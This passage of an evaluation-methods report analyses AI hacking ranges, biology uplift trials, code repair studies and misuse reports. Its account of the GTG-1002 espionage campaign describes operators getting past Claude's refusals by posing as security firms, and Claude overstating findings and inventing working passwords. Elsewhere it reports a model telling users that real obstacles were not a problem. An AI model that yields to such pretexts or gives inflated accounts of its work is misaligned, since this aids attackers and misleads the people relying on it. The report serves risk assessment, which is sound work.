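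A low token budget understates both what models can do and how fast they are improving. AISI estimates the length of hacking task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the strongest recent models, the estimate rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models make better use of a large budget than older ones, so the trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

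An attacker can afford many more tokens than a low cap allows. According to AISI, a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Ten attempts with Opus 4.6 would cost $850. A criminal group could easily afford this, as it could the cost per success of shorter challenges, so an evaluator who stops at a tenth of that budget measures a limit that the group would not face.

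Extra tokens do not always help. AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual token budget on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. It suspects that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work. A score that has stopped rising as the budget grows is better evidence of a real limit than a score measured at one budget.

Even then, the cause of a stall can be unclear. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI says the record of steps isn't enough to tell whether such a model lacks the skill for the next step or cannot keep a long plan together. The difference matters to a person trying to finish the attack, because a good planner could take over from a model that loses its place, but a missing skill has to come from an expert. On short tasks GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty, so planning may have been the problem,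 but AISI has few ranges and treats comparisons on them as weaker evidence.

### Partial credit in DeepRed

The DeepRed benchmark divides each hacking challenge into checkpoints, so agents can earn graded scores even when they finish almost none of the challenges. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (April 2026) reports on ten models, each with three attempts at ten vulnerable machines. In preliminary tests, no agent captured the final flag on any machine.

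| Model | Average share of checkpoints | Average turns used (of 60) | Average tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 35% | 57 | 32 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 22% | 60 | 44 |
| MiMo-V2 Flash | 20% | 60 | 58 |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 12% | 23 | 9 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 5% | 44 | 19 |

The agents did best on machines with a familiar pattern, in which a weakness in a website was followed by a way to gain administrator rights. They did worst where they had to find something unusual. Many earned checkpoints for reconnaissance and then failed at stages that needed planning. Some broke into an ordinary user account and searched for the flag without trying to gain administrator rights, and others kept repeating a failing command.

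DeepRed's attacking machine keeps its files throughout an attempt, so an agent can save what it has found. The agents rarely did so and often repeated earlier work. Someone who kept notes for the agent might have got further with the same model.

The strongest model used nearly all of its 60 turns, so the cap may have cut off some useful attempts. But most progress came in the first 20 turns, after which agents tended to get lost. Higher token use was not associated with higher scores. This does not conflict with AISI's results, because DeepRed compares different models at one limit, while AISI gave the same model increasing budgets. DeepRed also excluded models above a price limit and ran all ten with the same simple agent program. The 35% is therefore a result for fairly cheap models in a basic set-up, and it provides little evidence about the strongest systems of April 2026.

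Another weakness is that language models do the marking. One model summarises the record of an attempt and another decides which checkpoints the agent reached. The designers measured agreement with human markers using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Pairs of human markers averaged 0.78, and the best combination of summarising and judging models reached 0.72 against the humans. With one of the summarising models, agreement fell below zero whichever model did the judging.

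DeepRed's checkpoints follow one assumed route per machine. DeepRed acknowledges that a machine with several routes would need a separate list of checkpoints for each, but reports no such case among the attempts marked by hand. This is only mildly reassuring, because agents that complete a third of a route or less seldom get far enough to reveal another one.

### Uneven steps and absent defenders

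A step count weights all steps equally, but some are much harder than others. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of The Last Ones with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, and AISI found it level with Opus 4.6 until step 11. The first third of the attack therefore does little to distinguish a model that stalls there from one that gets halfway, and a model that averages 11 steps has not necessarily overcome a third of the difficulty.

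A stall can also hide what a model could do later in the attack. Cooling Tower is a range focused on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial part. AISI pointed out that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Neither the step count nor the pass-fail score could show whether it was, but an evaluator could find out by starting some attempts beyond the obstacle, as the milestone method does.

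A full completion in one kind of attack is weak evidence of ability in another. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once, but UK AISI / CAISI found that it never managed to run its own code using any of ExploitBench's 41 browser flaws, while the strongest models did so with 20 on average. Taking over a weak network evidently does not require the ability to write a browser exploit. Kimi K3 might be useful to a group that already has access to a small company, but it would not help one that needs a new way into Chrome.

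The most serious objection is that The Last Ones has no active defenders or security software and doesn't penalise an agent for setting off alerts. Its designers also built in a working path through the network, which a real company's network may not have. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once someone had given it access.

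Suppose, as an invented example, that defenders have a 5% chance at every step of noticing the intruder and shutting them out. The chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed is then 0.95³², or about 19%, so a model that finishes 60% of its attempts on the undefended range would finish about 12%. The chance of getting through the first eight steps unnoticed is still 66%. Defences of this kind reduce full completions far more than early progress. In a real company, early progress can already give an intruder passwords or files worth stealing, so an attack that would count as a failure on the range may still do harm, even where detection makes a full takeover unlikely.

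AISI planned to build ranges with monitoring and real-time incident response. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) provides some evidence on better-defended targets. It reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across various targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. In the same evaluation, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 51%. A range that does not penalise alerts would not measure evasion, because an agent there has no need to hide.

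## Biology trials with novices: steps reached, work completed and errors in plans

In the tests of exploits and network attacks, a model worked alone and a program could check the result. In biology somebody has to do the work by hand, so nobody can tell from a model's score alone what a beginner could achieve with its help. Researchers therefore run human uplift trials, which compare a group given AI models and the internet with a group given only the internet.

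### An eight-week trial in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest hands-on trial so far. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to a group with models and 76 to a group with only the internet. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions from late June to late August 2025.

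The participants worked on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They first had to show that they could measure small volumes accurately. They then had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a sample of RNA. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out one continuous procedure. The main outcome, registered in advance, was whether a participant finished the cell, DNA and virus tasks, which the researchers call the core sequence.

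Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions for reaching it. They had safety training but no other laboratory training, and they had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The group with AI models could use the strongest systems then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using such models before they were randomly assigned to groups. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

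The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, paid part of the cost and had a seat on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

A participant who finished every task would still have done only part of a real project. The trial left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified the DNA task and did not require participants to join the tasks together. Its pass-fail result therefore also measures partial progress, but through a whole project rather than a single task.

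### How many people finished

Four people with models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed the core sequence. The counts for individual tasks below follow from the differences and ratios Hong and colleagues report.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With models (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) |
| Growing cells | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) |
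| Assembling DNA | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) |
| Measuring RNA | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) |
| Core sequence (cells, DNA and virus) | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |

The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, but chance could explain each difference. The best evidence of a benefit is in growing cells, where a lead at least as large as the one observed would appear about 6% of the time if the models had no effect. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models and 63% of the others succeeded, and chance would produce a lead that large only 2.5% of the time. The 6% and 2.5% figures come from one-sided tests for a benefit, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks, so the cell result is only suggestive.

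The trial had too few participants for completion rates as low as those it recorded. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core sequence, and subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Most of the planning error came from two tasks. The team assumed that 58.5% of people with only the internet would assemble the DNA and that 42% would produce the virus, but only 18% and 12% did. Their assumption for growing cells was about right, at 53% compared with an actual 55%.

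With so few completions, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. The odds of finishing are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of finishing, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3, which would raise the rate to about 17%. The ratio of the two observed completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with models cutting a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

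Ability also clustered strongly in a few people. If skill at assembling DNA were unrelated to skill at producing the virus, about 1.7 people in the internet group and 2.2 in the model group would have managed both. At least five in the internet group and four in the model group did. Because of this clustering, multiplying the average success rates for each step underestimates how many people complete both.

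### How far people got

Completion rates don't show how far people got, so Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the measuring exercise into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models led at every step except the final step of the DNA task. The researchers then estimated, for each task, how much more likely a person with models was to reach a later step. The estimated probability that models helped ranged from 81% to 96% across the four tasks.

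A lead at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps within a task are not independent, so a group that leads early tends to stay ahead. Suppose 60 people in one group and 50 in another start a task, and half of those remaining in each group pass each later step. The first group leads 30 to 25, then 15 to 12 or 13, and so on, although its members were better only at starting.

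Many of the steps also measure whether participants get started. Four of the 22 record only that a participant reported beginning a task, and three more record a request for materials, whether or not the materials were right. Someone who has done no laboratory work can therefore pass about a third of the steps. Getting started matters for a real novice, who might otherwise give up, but it is a much smaller achievement than producing a working sample.

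The method behind the 81% to 96% figures is also limited because it assumes that models change the odds by the same factor at every step of a task. On the DNA task, the model group led until the last step and then fell behind, so a single factor obscures a reversal at the step that matters most.

Hong and colleagues also combined the pass-fail results from all five tasks in one statistical model that accounts for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true factor is above 1. For the core sequence, the same model gives a factor of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

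The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, which gave them more freedom to pick a favourable method than a plan fixed in advance would have. They did compare four versions of the model, and the pooled estimates broadly agreed. The estimates also call for caution because most of the information in the combined model comes from the measuring and cell tasks, which many people passed, and little comes from the DNA and virus tasks, where novices got stuck.

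The pass-fail and graded results are compatible. Only nine people completed the core sequence, so that comparison can't rule out a large effect in either direction. The graded results cover all 153 people but mostly describe the early and easier parts of the work. Mid-2025 models probably helped novices start the work and grow cells, but made little difference to the hardest steps.

### Whether an early lead would have lasted

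Hong and colleagues argue that progress matters even without completion, because people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually than people who fail early. This is surely true of people working without help, partly because those who get far are more capable to begin with. But a model can move a novice several steps forward without making the novice more capable, which weakens the link between steps reached and eventual success.

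In the DNA task, participants had to analyse sequences and choose the right fragments and reagents, and the models often got these wrong. Participants with models sent their first request for materials sooner than the others, but they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. Asking sooner did not bring them closer to a finished sample.

Before the trial began, the researchers also set a milestone for each task, fairly late in the work. Comparing the milestones reached with the tasks completed shows where an early lead lasted. The counts are calculated from the reported percentages.

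| Task | Reached the milestone, internet only | Reached the milestone, with models | Finished, internet only | Finished, with models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 49 | 58 | 42 | 53 |
| Assembling DNA | 18 | 22 | 14 | 12 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 10 | 10 | 9 | 14 |
| Measuring RNA | 7 | 14 | 5 | 8 |

In the cell-growing task, the model group was ahead at the milestone and stayed ahead. In both groups, about nine in ten people who reached the milestone went on to finish. In the DNA task, 14 of the 18 internet users who reached the milestone finished, compared with 12 of the 22 model users. Chance could easily produce this gap in such small groups, so it doesn't show that models made people worse at the end of the task. But the DNA result also doesn't support the idea that people who reach the milestone with a model's help are as likely to finish as people who reach it without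 one.

In the virus task, fourteen people with models finished but only ten reached the milestone, so at least four finished without passing through the supposed intermediate stage. The milestone measured a related quality of the sample that turned out not to be necessary. The researchers had also lowered the finishing standard to a fifth of its original level because participants had received only small amounts of material. They made this change before they knew which participants were in which group. Like the V8 exploits that never caused a crash, these results show that a milestone may not lie on every route to the goal.

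The best argument that the model group's partial progress signals real risk is that participants had limited time. People with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average, and the typical successful participant needed three attempts, compared with four in the group without models. The trial stopped after eight weeks, and the RNA task opened only at the 23rd session, while a real novice could go on for months. More weeks would probably have let some of the model group finish tasks they had partly completed. Extra time would help least with the DNA task, where participants needed a correct answer that the models often failed to give.

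Participants with access to models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded an image, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. People who used the models more did not clearly do better at growing cells, although the estimate is too imprecise to exclude a benefit. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to rate them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

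Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between these results and the models' high scores on biology questions. First, experts write such questions in technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Second, participants may have used only part of the models' abilities. If poor prompting was the main problem, uplift could grow as people gain practice, even if the models don't improve.

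### Novices at a computer

A study of similar models found a far larger effect when the tasks required no laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered the question sets over two months, switching between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and each usually did one long coding task, with or without models. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a single question to 13 hours for the longest task.

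Across all tasks, novices' accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, an increase by a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on solving virology problems | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
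| Questions on working with human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Coding task on gene fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | not tested |
| Long-form virology design | 58.2% | 53.4% | not tested |

Novices with models outscored experts on three of the four question sets that both groups took. On the fourth, which covered molecular biology techniques, experts scored 32.5% and novices with models scored 25.3%. The comparison favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question, while experts had 15 to 30.

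In several question sets, participants had to choose every correct statement from a list, and a single mistake made the answer wrong. Zhang and colleagues also calculated a graded score by counting how many additions or removals would have corrected each answer. Novices with models did better on both the pass-fail and graded scores at every checkpoint. The questions were short and separate, so there were many passes to count and no need to predict how an unfinished chain of steps would end.

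The long-form virology task, the one closest to a complete project, was the exception. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models made no difference there because every participant received the published paper containing the key information and only had to interpret it. This supports the view that models help most when the hard part is finding information. The evidence is limited, because the participants' instructions left out a section that accounted for three of the ten marking criteria in the last part.

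The study has other weaknesses. Six of the eight sets depend on the same ten people. Most participants earned an hourly wage with no reward for correct answers, so those without models had little reason to persist. The laboratory trial, by contrast, paid a bonus for completion. A few participants found some of the questions online. These weaknesses could not plausibly explain the whole gap, which appeared on seven of the eight sets.

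The size of the gap matters less than what the participants had to produce. An on-screen task is complete once the answer is right, but a novice in a laboratory still has to recognise that the answer is right, find the correct materials and carry out the work without spoiling the sample. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, but their tasks did not test hands-on skill, and they call the effect in physical laboratories an open question. The eight-week trial partly answers that question for models of the same generation, and its estimate of 1.4 is much smaller than theirs.

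Models alone often outscored the novices who used them. On the molecular biology set, the best model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices who used models. Some of the information a model can provide is lost when a novice has to decide which advice to follow. Testing a model alone can therefore overestimate how much the model would help a novice, while a trial with inexperienced users can underestimate how much it would help a more practised user.

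### Grading written plans

A plan shows more progress than a correct answer but less than a finished experiment. Anthropic has run several trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other group could also use a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Experts graded each plan against detailed criteria covering the main steps of the process.

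The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) adds that Anthropic recruited the 8 to 10 people in each group through two contracting firms and that the consultancy Deloitte did the grading. With groups that small, one unusually able participant can noticeably shift the average. The paper compared seven AI developers in July 2025 and found no such trial at the other six.

Because a rubric gives partial credit, its total can hide a fatal error. A plan that meets 46 of 50 equally weighted criteria scores 92%, whether the other four are trivial omissions or errors that would each make the whole plan fail.

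For this reason, graders in Anthropic's newer trials also count critical failures, which are errors that would ruin the whole plan. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (April 2026) covers two such trials, one on virology laboratory protocols and one on scenarios for a catastrophic attack. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the card's chapter on biology and other risks, protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the scenario trial, the graders found no plan that both benefited greatly from the model and was likely to succeed.

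The number of failures did not fall steadily, since Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5. If the groups were as small as in 2025, differences of one failure between models may be partly due to chance.

What matters to an attacker is how many critical failures remain after the finisher has gone over the plan. A simple model shows how much depends on that person. Assume that critical failures occur independently at an average of m per plan, and that the finisher finds and repairs a share r of them. The chance that none remain is then

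P(no critical failure left) = e^(−m(1 − r))

| Model that helped to write the plan | Average critical failures (m) | Finisher repairs none | Finisher repairs half | Finisher repairs nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | 0.1% | 4% | 52% |
| Opus 4.5 | 5.6 | 0.4% | 6% | 57% |
| Mythos Preview | 4.3 | 1.4% | 12% | 65% |

Cutting the average number of errors per plan from 6.6 to 4.3 removes a third of them, but it makes an error-free plan ten times as likely for someone who repairs nothing. Even then, that person's chance is only about one in 70. Someone who can repair nine errors in ten has a better than even chance of an error-free plan with any of the three models, so the chance depends far more on the person's ability to repair errors than on which model they use.

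These percentages are illustrative, and the real ones could be higher or lower. Errors probably cluster in weak plans, so more plans would be error-free than the formula predicts. But an error that someone spots may still be hard to fix, and a plan with no critical failures on paper can still fail in the lab, where most participants in the eight-week trial failed.

*RSP Evaluations* reports that Mythos Preview, working alone, scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long automated virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. These tasks differ from the protocol trial, so the scores don't contradict the count of 4.3 critical failures. But a reader who saw only the automated scores would be much more alarmed about what a person could do with the model.

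The same problem appears in a test that asks a model to design DNA that would pass the safety checks of companies that make DNA to order and would also work as intended. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, reports that the model earned full marks on two of the five criteria but met all five for only one of ten pathogens. Anthropic intends to drop the test, partly because the automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept designs that would not, which would make even the count of finished designs unreliable.

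### Errors that users don't catch

Anthropic asked specialists in biology and chemical defence to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate them for uplift and feasibility. Uplift runs from 0, for no more than a textbook offers, to 4, for insight that few experts could give. Feasibility runs from 0 to 3. A plan that scores 1 has gaps that need substantial outside expertise, while a motivated expert could carry out a plan that scores 3 without significant changes. The feasibility score in effect measures the remaining work, which an ordinary rubric total leaves out.

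The biology experts gave the model a median uplift score of 2, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. They judged the scenarios largely feasible. Anthropic's fellows with scientific training tried to design a new or enhanced agent under similar instructions, but graders rated their plans only marginally feasible because of significant gaps. The model helped both groups, but the plans were better when the people guiding it knew the field. No group worked without a model, and some of the experts' advantage must come from knowledge they already had.

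The reviewers also found that the model gave optimistic first plans, told users that real obstacles were not a problem, and readily revised its plans when someone objected. Some of its figures were wrong by a factor of ten, and others were guesses. Anthropic reports that people who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while people who did not carried them into their plans. The errors may have been worse in the version the reviewers used, from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards.

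This pattern limits how far a plan with hidden errors can help a novice. A novice who sees a gap in a partial result knows where to look for help, but a fluent plan with a wrong number in it gives no sign of the error.

General scientific training may be enough to catch many of these errors. In a separate exercise on defending crops against an engineered disease, Anthropic paired each of five biologists with doctorates with an expert in using language models for 16 hours. The two teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, but graders could not reliably tell their submissions apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The plant disease specialists were better at noticing small technical problems, including one that the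 model had not mentioned. All five biologists had far more training than the novices in the laboratory trial, and five teams are too few to draw firm conclusions about specialists or generalists.

The small number of judges also affects the ratings. Two of the chemistry experts compared the model to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated its uplift 0. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the rare specialists needed for a new weapon. But it objects that the evidence may rest on fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic has disclosed no independent check of its conclusions on chemical and biological risk.

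### The missing trial with 2026 models

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a hands-on trial of novices using a 2026 model. Participants in the eight-week trial had access to GPT-5 only from 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 only from 18 August, four days before the trial ended, so most of the work relied on older systems. Scores on computer-based tests have risen since. On the virology questions, *RSP Evaluations* gives 0.48 for Opus 4.6 and 0.57 for Mythos Preview, against 0.22 for experts. Anthropic reports 0.58 for Mythos 5.1 in September, about the same as in April. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because novices may get better at using the models and developers may build laboratory tools around them.

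Repeating the trial in the same form would be expensive. If about 6.6% of people with only internet access again finished, a new trial would need roughly 440 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. That is nearly six times as many as Hong and colleagues had, and each person would need weeks of laboratory time.

A smaller trial could start every participant at the step where novices got stuck. If both groups began the DNA task with the correct materials, the researchers could see whether a model helps with the rest of the task, without first losing most people to earlier failures. Another group could start one step earlier and choose the materials themselves, which would show whether newer models now give the right answer there. The researchers could then remove steps that record only the start of a task from the score.

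## Evidence from people who complete unfinished work

Most novices in the eight-week laboratory trial could not finish the tasks they had started, with or without a model. Other people are better placed to finish work that a model, a colleague or a published document leaves incomplete. Evidence of how well they do comes from repairs to AI-written code, attacks that exploit published flaws, intrusions run with AI help, and secret weapons programmes.

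### Repairing code that nearly works

Ordinary programming provides the most direct estimates of repair time. METR's *Research Update* (2025) uses 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, whose own developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. A simple agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted the tasks without seeing the developers' tests, and its code passed those tests 38% of the time.

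METR then reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Four of the attempts had passed the tests, but none was good enough for the project to accept without changes. METR estimated how long a person would need to fix each one. The figure below for failed attempts follows from the other two, and the time to do a task from scratch is the average for the whole set of tasks.

| Agent's code | Attempts | Estimated repair time | Time from scratch | Saving |
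|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 4 | 26 minutes | 78 minutes | 67% |
| Failed the tests | 11 | about 48 minutes | 78 minutes | about 39% |
| All reviewed attempts | 15 | 42 minutes | 78 minutes | 46% |

The eleven failed attempts get no credit under pass-fail scoring, but by these estimates they would still have saved a competent developer more than a third of the work. Test results were also an unreliable indicator of how much work remained. In one task the agent handled the main case but ignored a rule about custom settings, so it failed two tests, and METR estimated that the repair would take 20 minutes. In another the agent's code worked correctly but lacked proper tests and documentation, and it needed an estimated 30 minutes of further work.

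The estimates probably make the agent's work look more useful than it is. METR's staff could see what was wrong with each attempt by comparing it with the solution the project had accepted, whereas a person without the answer has to find the faults first. METR calls the figures very rough. The tasks also came from an earlier METR trial in which experienced developers took longer when they used AI. Those developers used AI as they worked rather than repairing a finished attempt, so the results don't conflict, but the trial shows that estimated time savings can fail to appear in practice.

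How much checking a finisher can afford depends on how often the result is any good. Let T be the time the work takes from scratch, r the time to repair a usable result, u the chance that the result is usable, and c the time it takes to check. A finisher who checks first, and starts afresh when the result is useless, spends c + u × r + (1 − u) × T on average. That is less than T only if

c < u × (T − r)

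In METR's averages, repairing a result takes 36 minutes less than doing the task from scratch. If every result is worth repairing, the help saves time as long as checking each one takes less than 36 minutes. If half the results are worthless, the limit falls to 18 minutes.

In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers, who know a project's code and decide which changes it accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark uses real software problems and scores solutions by running tests. The solutions came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5 from autumn 2025. METR didn't tell the reviewers which code was AI-written.

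The maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had adopted. They also rated how close each solution was to being acceptable. On METR's averages, about two thirds of the solutions that passed the tests but failed review scored below 80%. In the maintainers' judgment, most of the rejected work therefore needed more than minor fixes, though they also rated 15% of the human changes below 80%.

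METR asked the maintainers how long they would need to write a proper solution from scratch but published no repair times. It suggests timing the whole process in a future study. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults, so it doesn't claim that the models can't do better.

Attackers have lower standards in some respects. Among the four attempts in the 2025 study that passed the tests, the most common faults were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy formatting, none of which matters in an exploit. Three of the four had no fault in their core function, so someone who only needed the code to run could have used them immediately. But an attacker may need an exploit to be reliable and hard to notice. A test that only checks whether the exploit works once would miss both, just as the projects' tests missed what the maintainers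 cared about.

### Published proofs of concept

When someone publishes a proof of concept for attacking a software flaw, anyone can finish the work, so the record of later attacks shows roughly how often people do. *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) examines this with a method that researchers used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. They compared the past habits of lung cancer patients with those of similar people who did not have the disease. In the software version, the cases are flaws that attackers have used, and the factors include a high severity rating, a public proof of concept, and inclusion in the exploit kits that criminals trade.

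Allodi and Massacci drew on the main public list of known flaws, a public database of exploits, a collection of black-market kits, and records of real attacks kept by the security company Symantec. The quantity they wanted was the risk that a defender removes by fixing every flaw with a given factor:

risk reduction = P(attack, given the factor) − P(attack, without the factor)

*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013) reports that fixing a flaw because of its high severity rating reduced risk negligibly. Adding a public proof of concept as a reason gave "some additional but not large risk reduction". Fixing flaws that appeared on the black market reduced risk about as much as wearing a seat belt does.

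When a flaw is in an exploit kit, somebody has already made the exploit reliable and packaged it for customers who couldn't write it. The gap between how well public proofs of concept and kits predict attacks therefore supports the view that an unfinished exploit is much less useful to attackers than a finished one. But kit makers choose flaws that criminals already want to use, so kits would predict attacks even if finishing an exploit were easy. Public exploit databases also include some complete exploits, so the effect of truly unfinished code may be even smaller.

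The data are biased in the sceptics' favour because Symantec could record only the attacks it detected, and mass attacks are far easier to detect than a single careful intrusion. If a state agency turned a proof of concept into an exploit for one target, the flaw could easily be counted as never attacked. Allodi and Massacci also found no factor whose absence showed that a flaw was safe, so a defender can't assume that a flaw is safe because it has no public exploit.

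The bigger problem is that this evidence dates from 2013, when a skilled person had to supply the remaining work. A model may now do much of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Chinese-speaking espionage group (GTG-10007). The group's AI agents took apart the software of network appliances, looked up earlier proofs of concept while forming ideas about possible flaws, wrote exploits, and revised them by testing on laboratory copies until they worked. One workflow identified more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

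Published, unfinished code now feeds an automated process, though Anthropic does not say how much it contributed. Other attacks in the same report relied on familiar methods such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched devices, and Anthropic says none of them depended on an entirely new technique. These attacks suggest that unfinished code matters less, because an attacker who can buy a password has little reason to finish someone else's exploit. Repeating the case-control study on flaws published since 2025 would show whether the modest effect of a proof of concept has grown.

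### An espionage campaign with people at the approval gates

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

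Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort. The people built the software that directed the model, chose the targets, and got past the model's refusals by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. After that, they mostly made decisions, such as approving the move from studying a target to attacking it, the use of stolen passwords to reach more machines, and the final choice of data to take.

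| Stage | Model's work | People's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw and getting in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes to review the findings and approve the attack |
| Taking data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes to review the findings and approve what to take |

Approving the first stage for all 30 targets would take one person five hours, at ten minutes each. If these timings are typical, a small team could supervise far more intrusions than it could carry out by hand.

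The share of the work needs careful interpretation, however. Anthropic inferred it from the pace and volume of requests and from patterns of activity, and scanning a network produces many requests but requires little thought. The share is a kind of step count, so, like the step counts on simulated networks, it gives almost no weight to a person who makes the one difficult decision.

The timings also leave out the work of checking Claude's results. Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every claimed result, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic does not say how many claims were false or how long the checking took.

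Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. Anyone can test a password by trying to log in, but recognising that a supposed secret is already public takes knowledge of the subject, which a spy agency presumably has and a lone criminal may not.

Even the easy check is risky on a live network. Suppose, for illustration, that one claimed password in five works and that each failed login has a 5% chance of alerting the defenders. The operators would average four failures before a success, and the chance of four failures going unnoticed is only about 81%. An exploit developer working on a private copy of a program can discard bad results without that risk.

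The group had an advantage that most evaluators don't give their agents. The model kept written records of the services it had found, the passwords it had collected and the progress of each attack, so operators could pause an attack, resume it later or pass it to a colleague without losing earlier steps. Anthropic also saw signs that the group handed its access to other teams for longer-term use, which would make one team's final result a partial result for the next.

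Anthropic saw only what happened through Claude, and it doesn't explain why the attacks on most of the 30 targets apparently failed. The report also includes no technical traces, such as network addresses, that outsiders could use to check its account.

### Attackers who test what the model gives them

The GTG-1002 campaign was not typical of how attackers used AI at the time. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared the accounts' requests with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the methods attackers use.

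| What the account used the model for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware or other tools | 69% |
| Hiding files or code from detection | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 56% |
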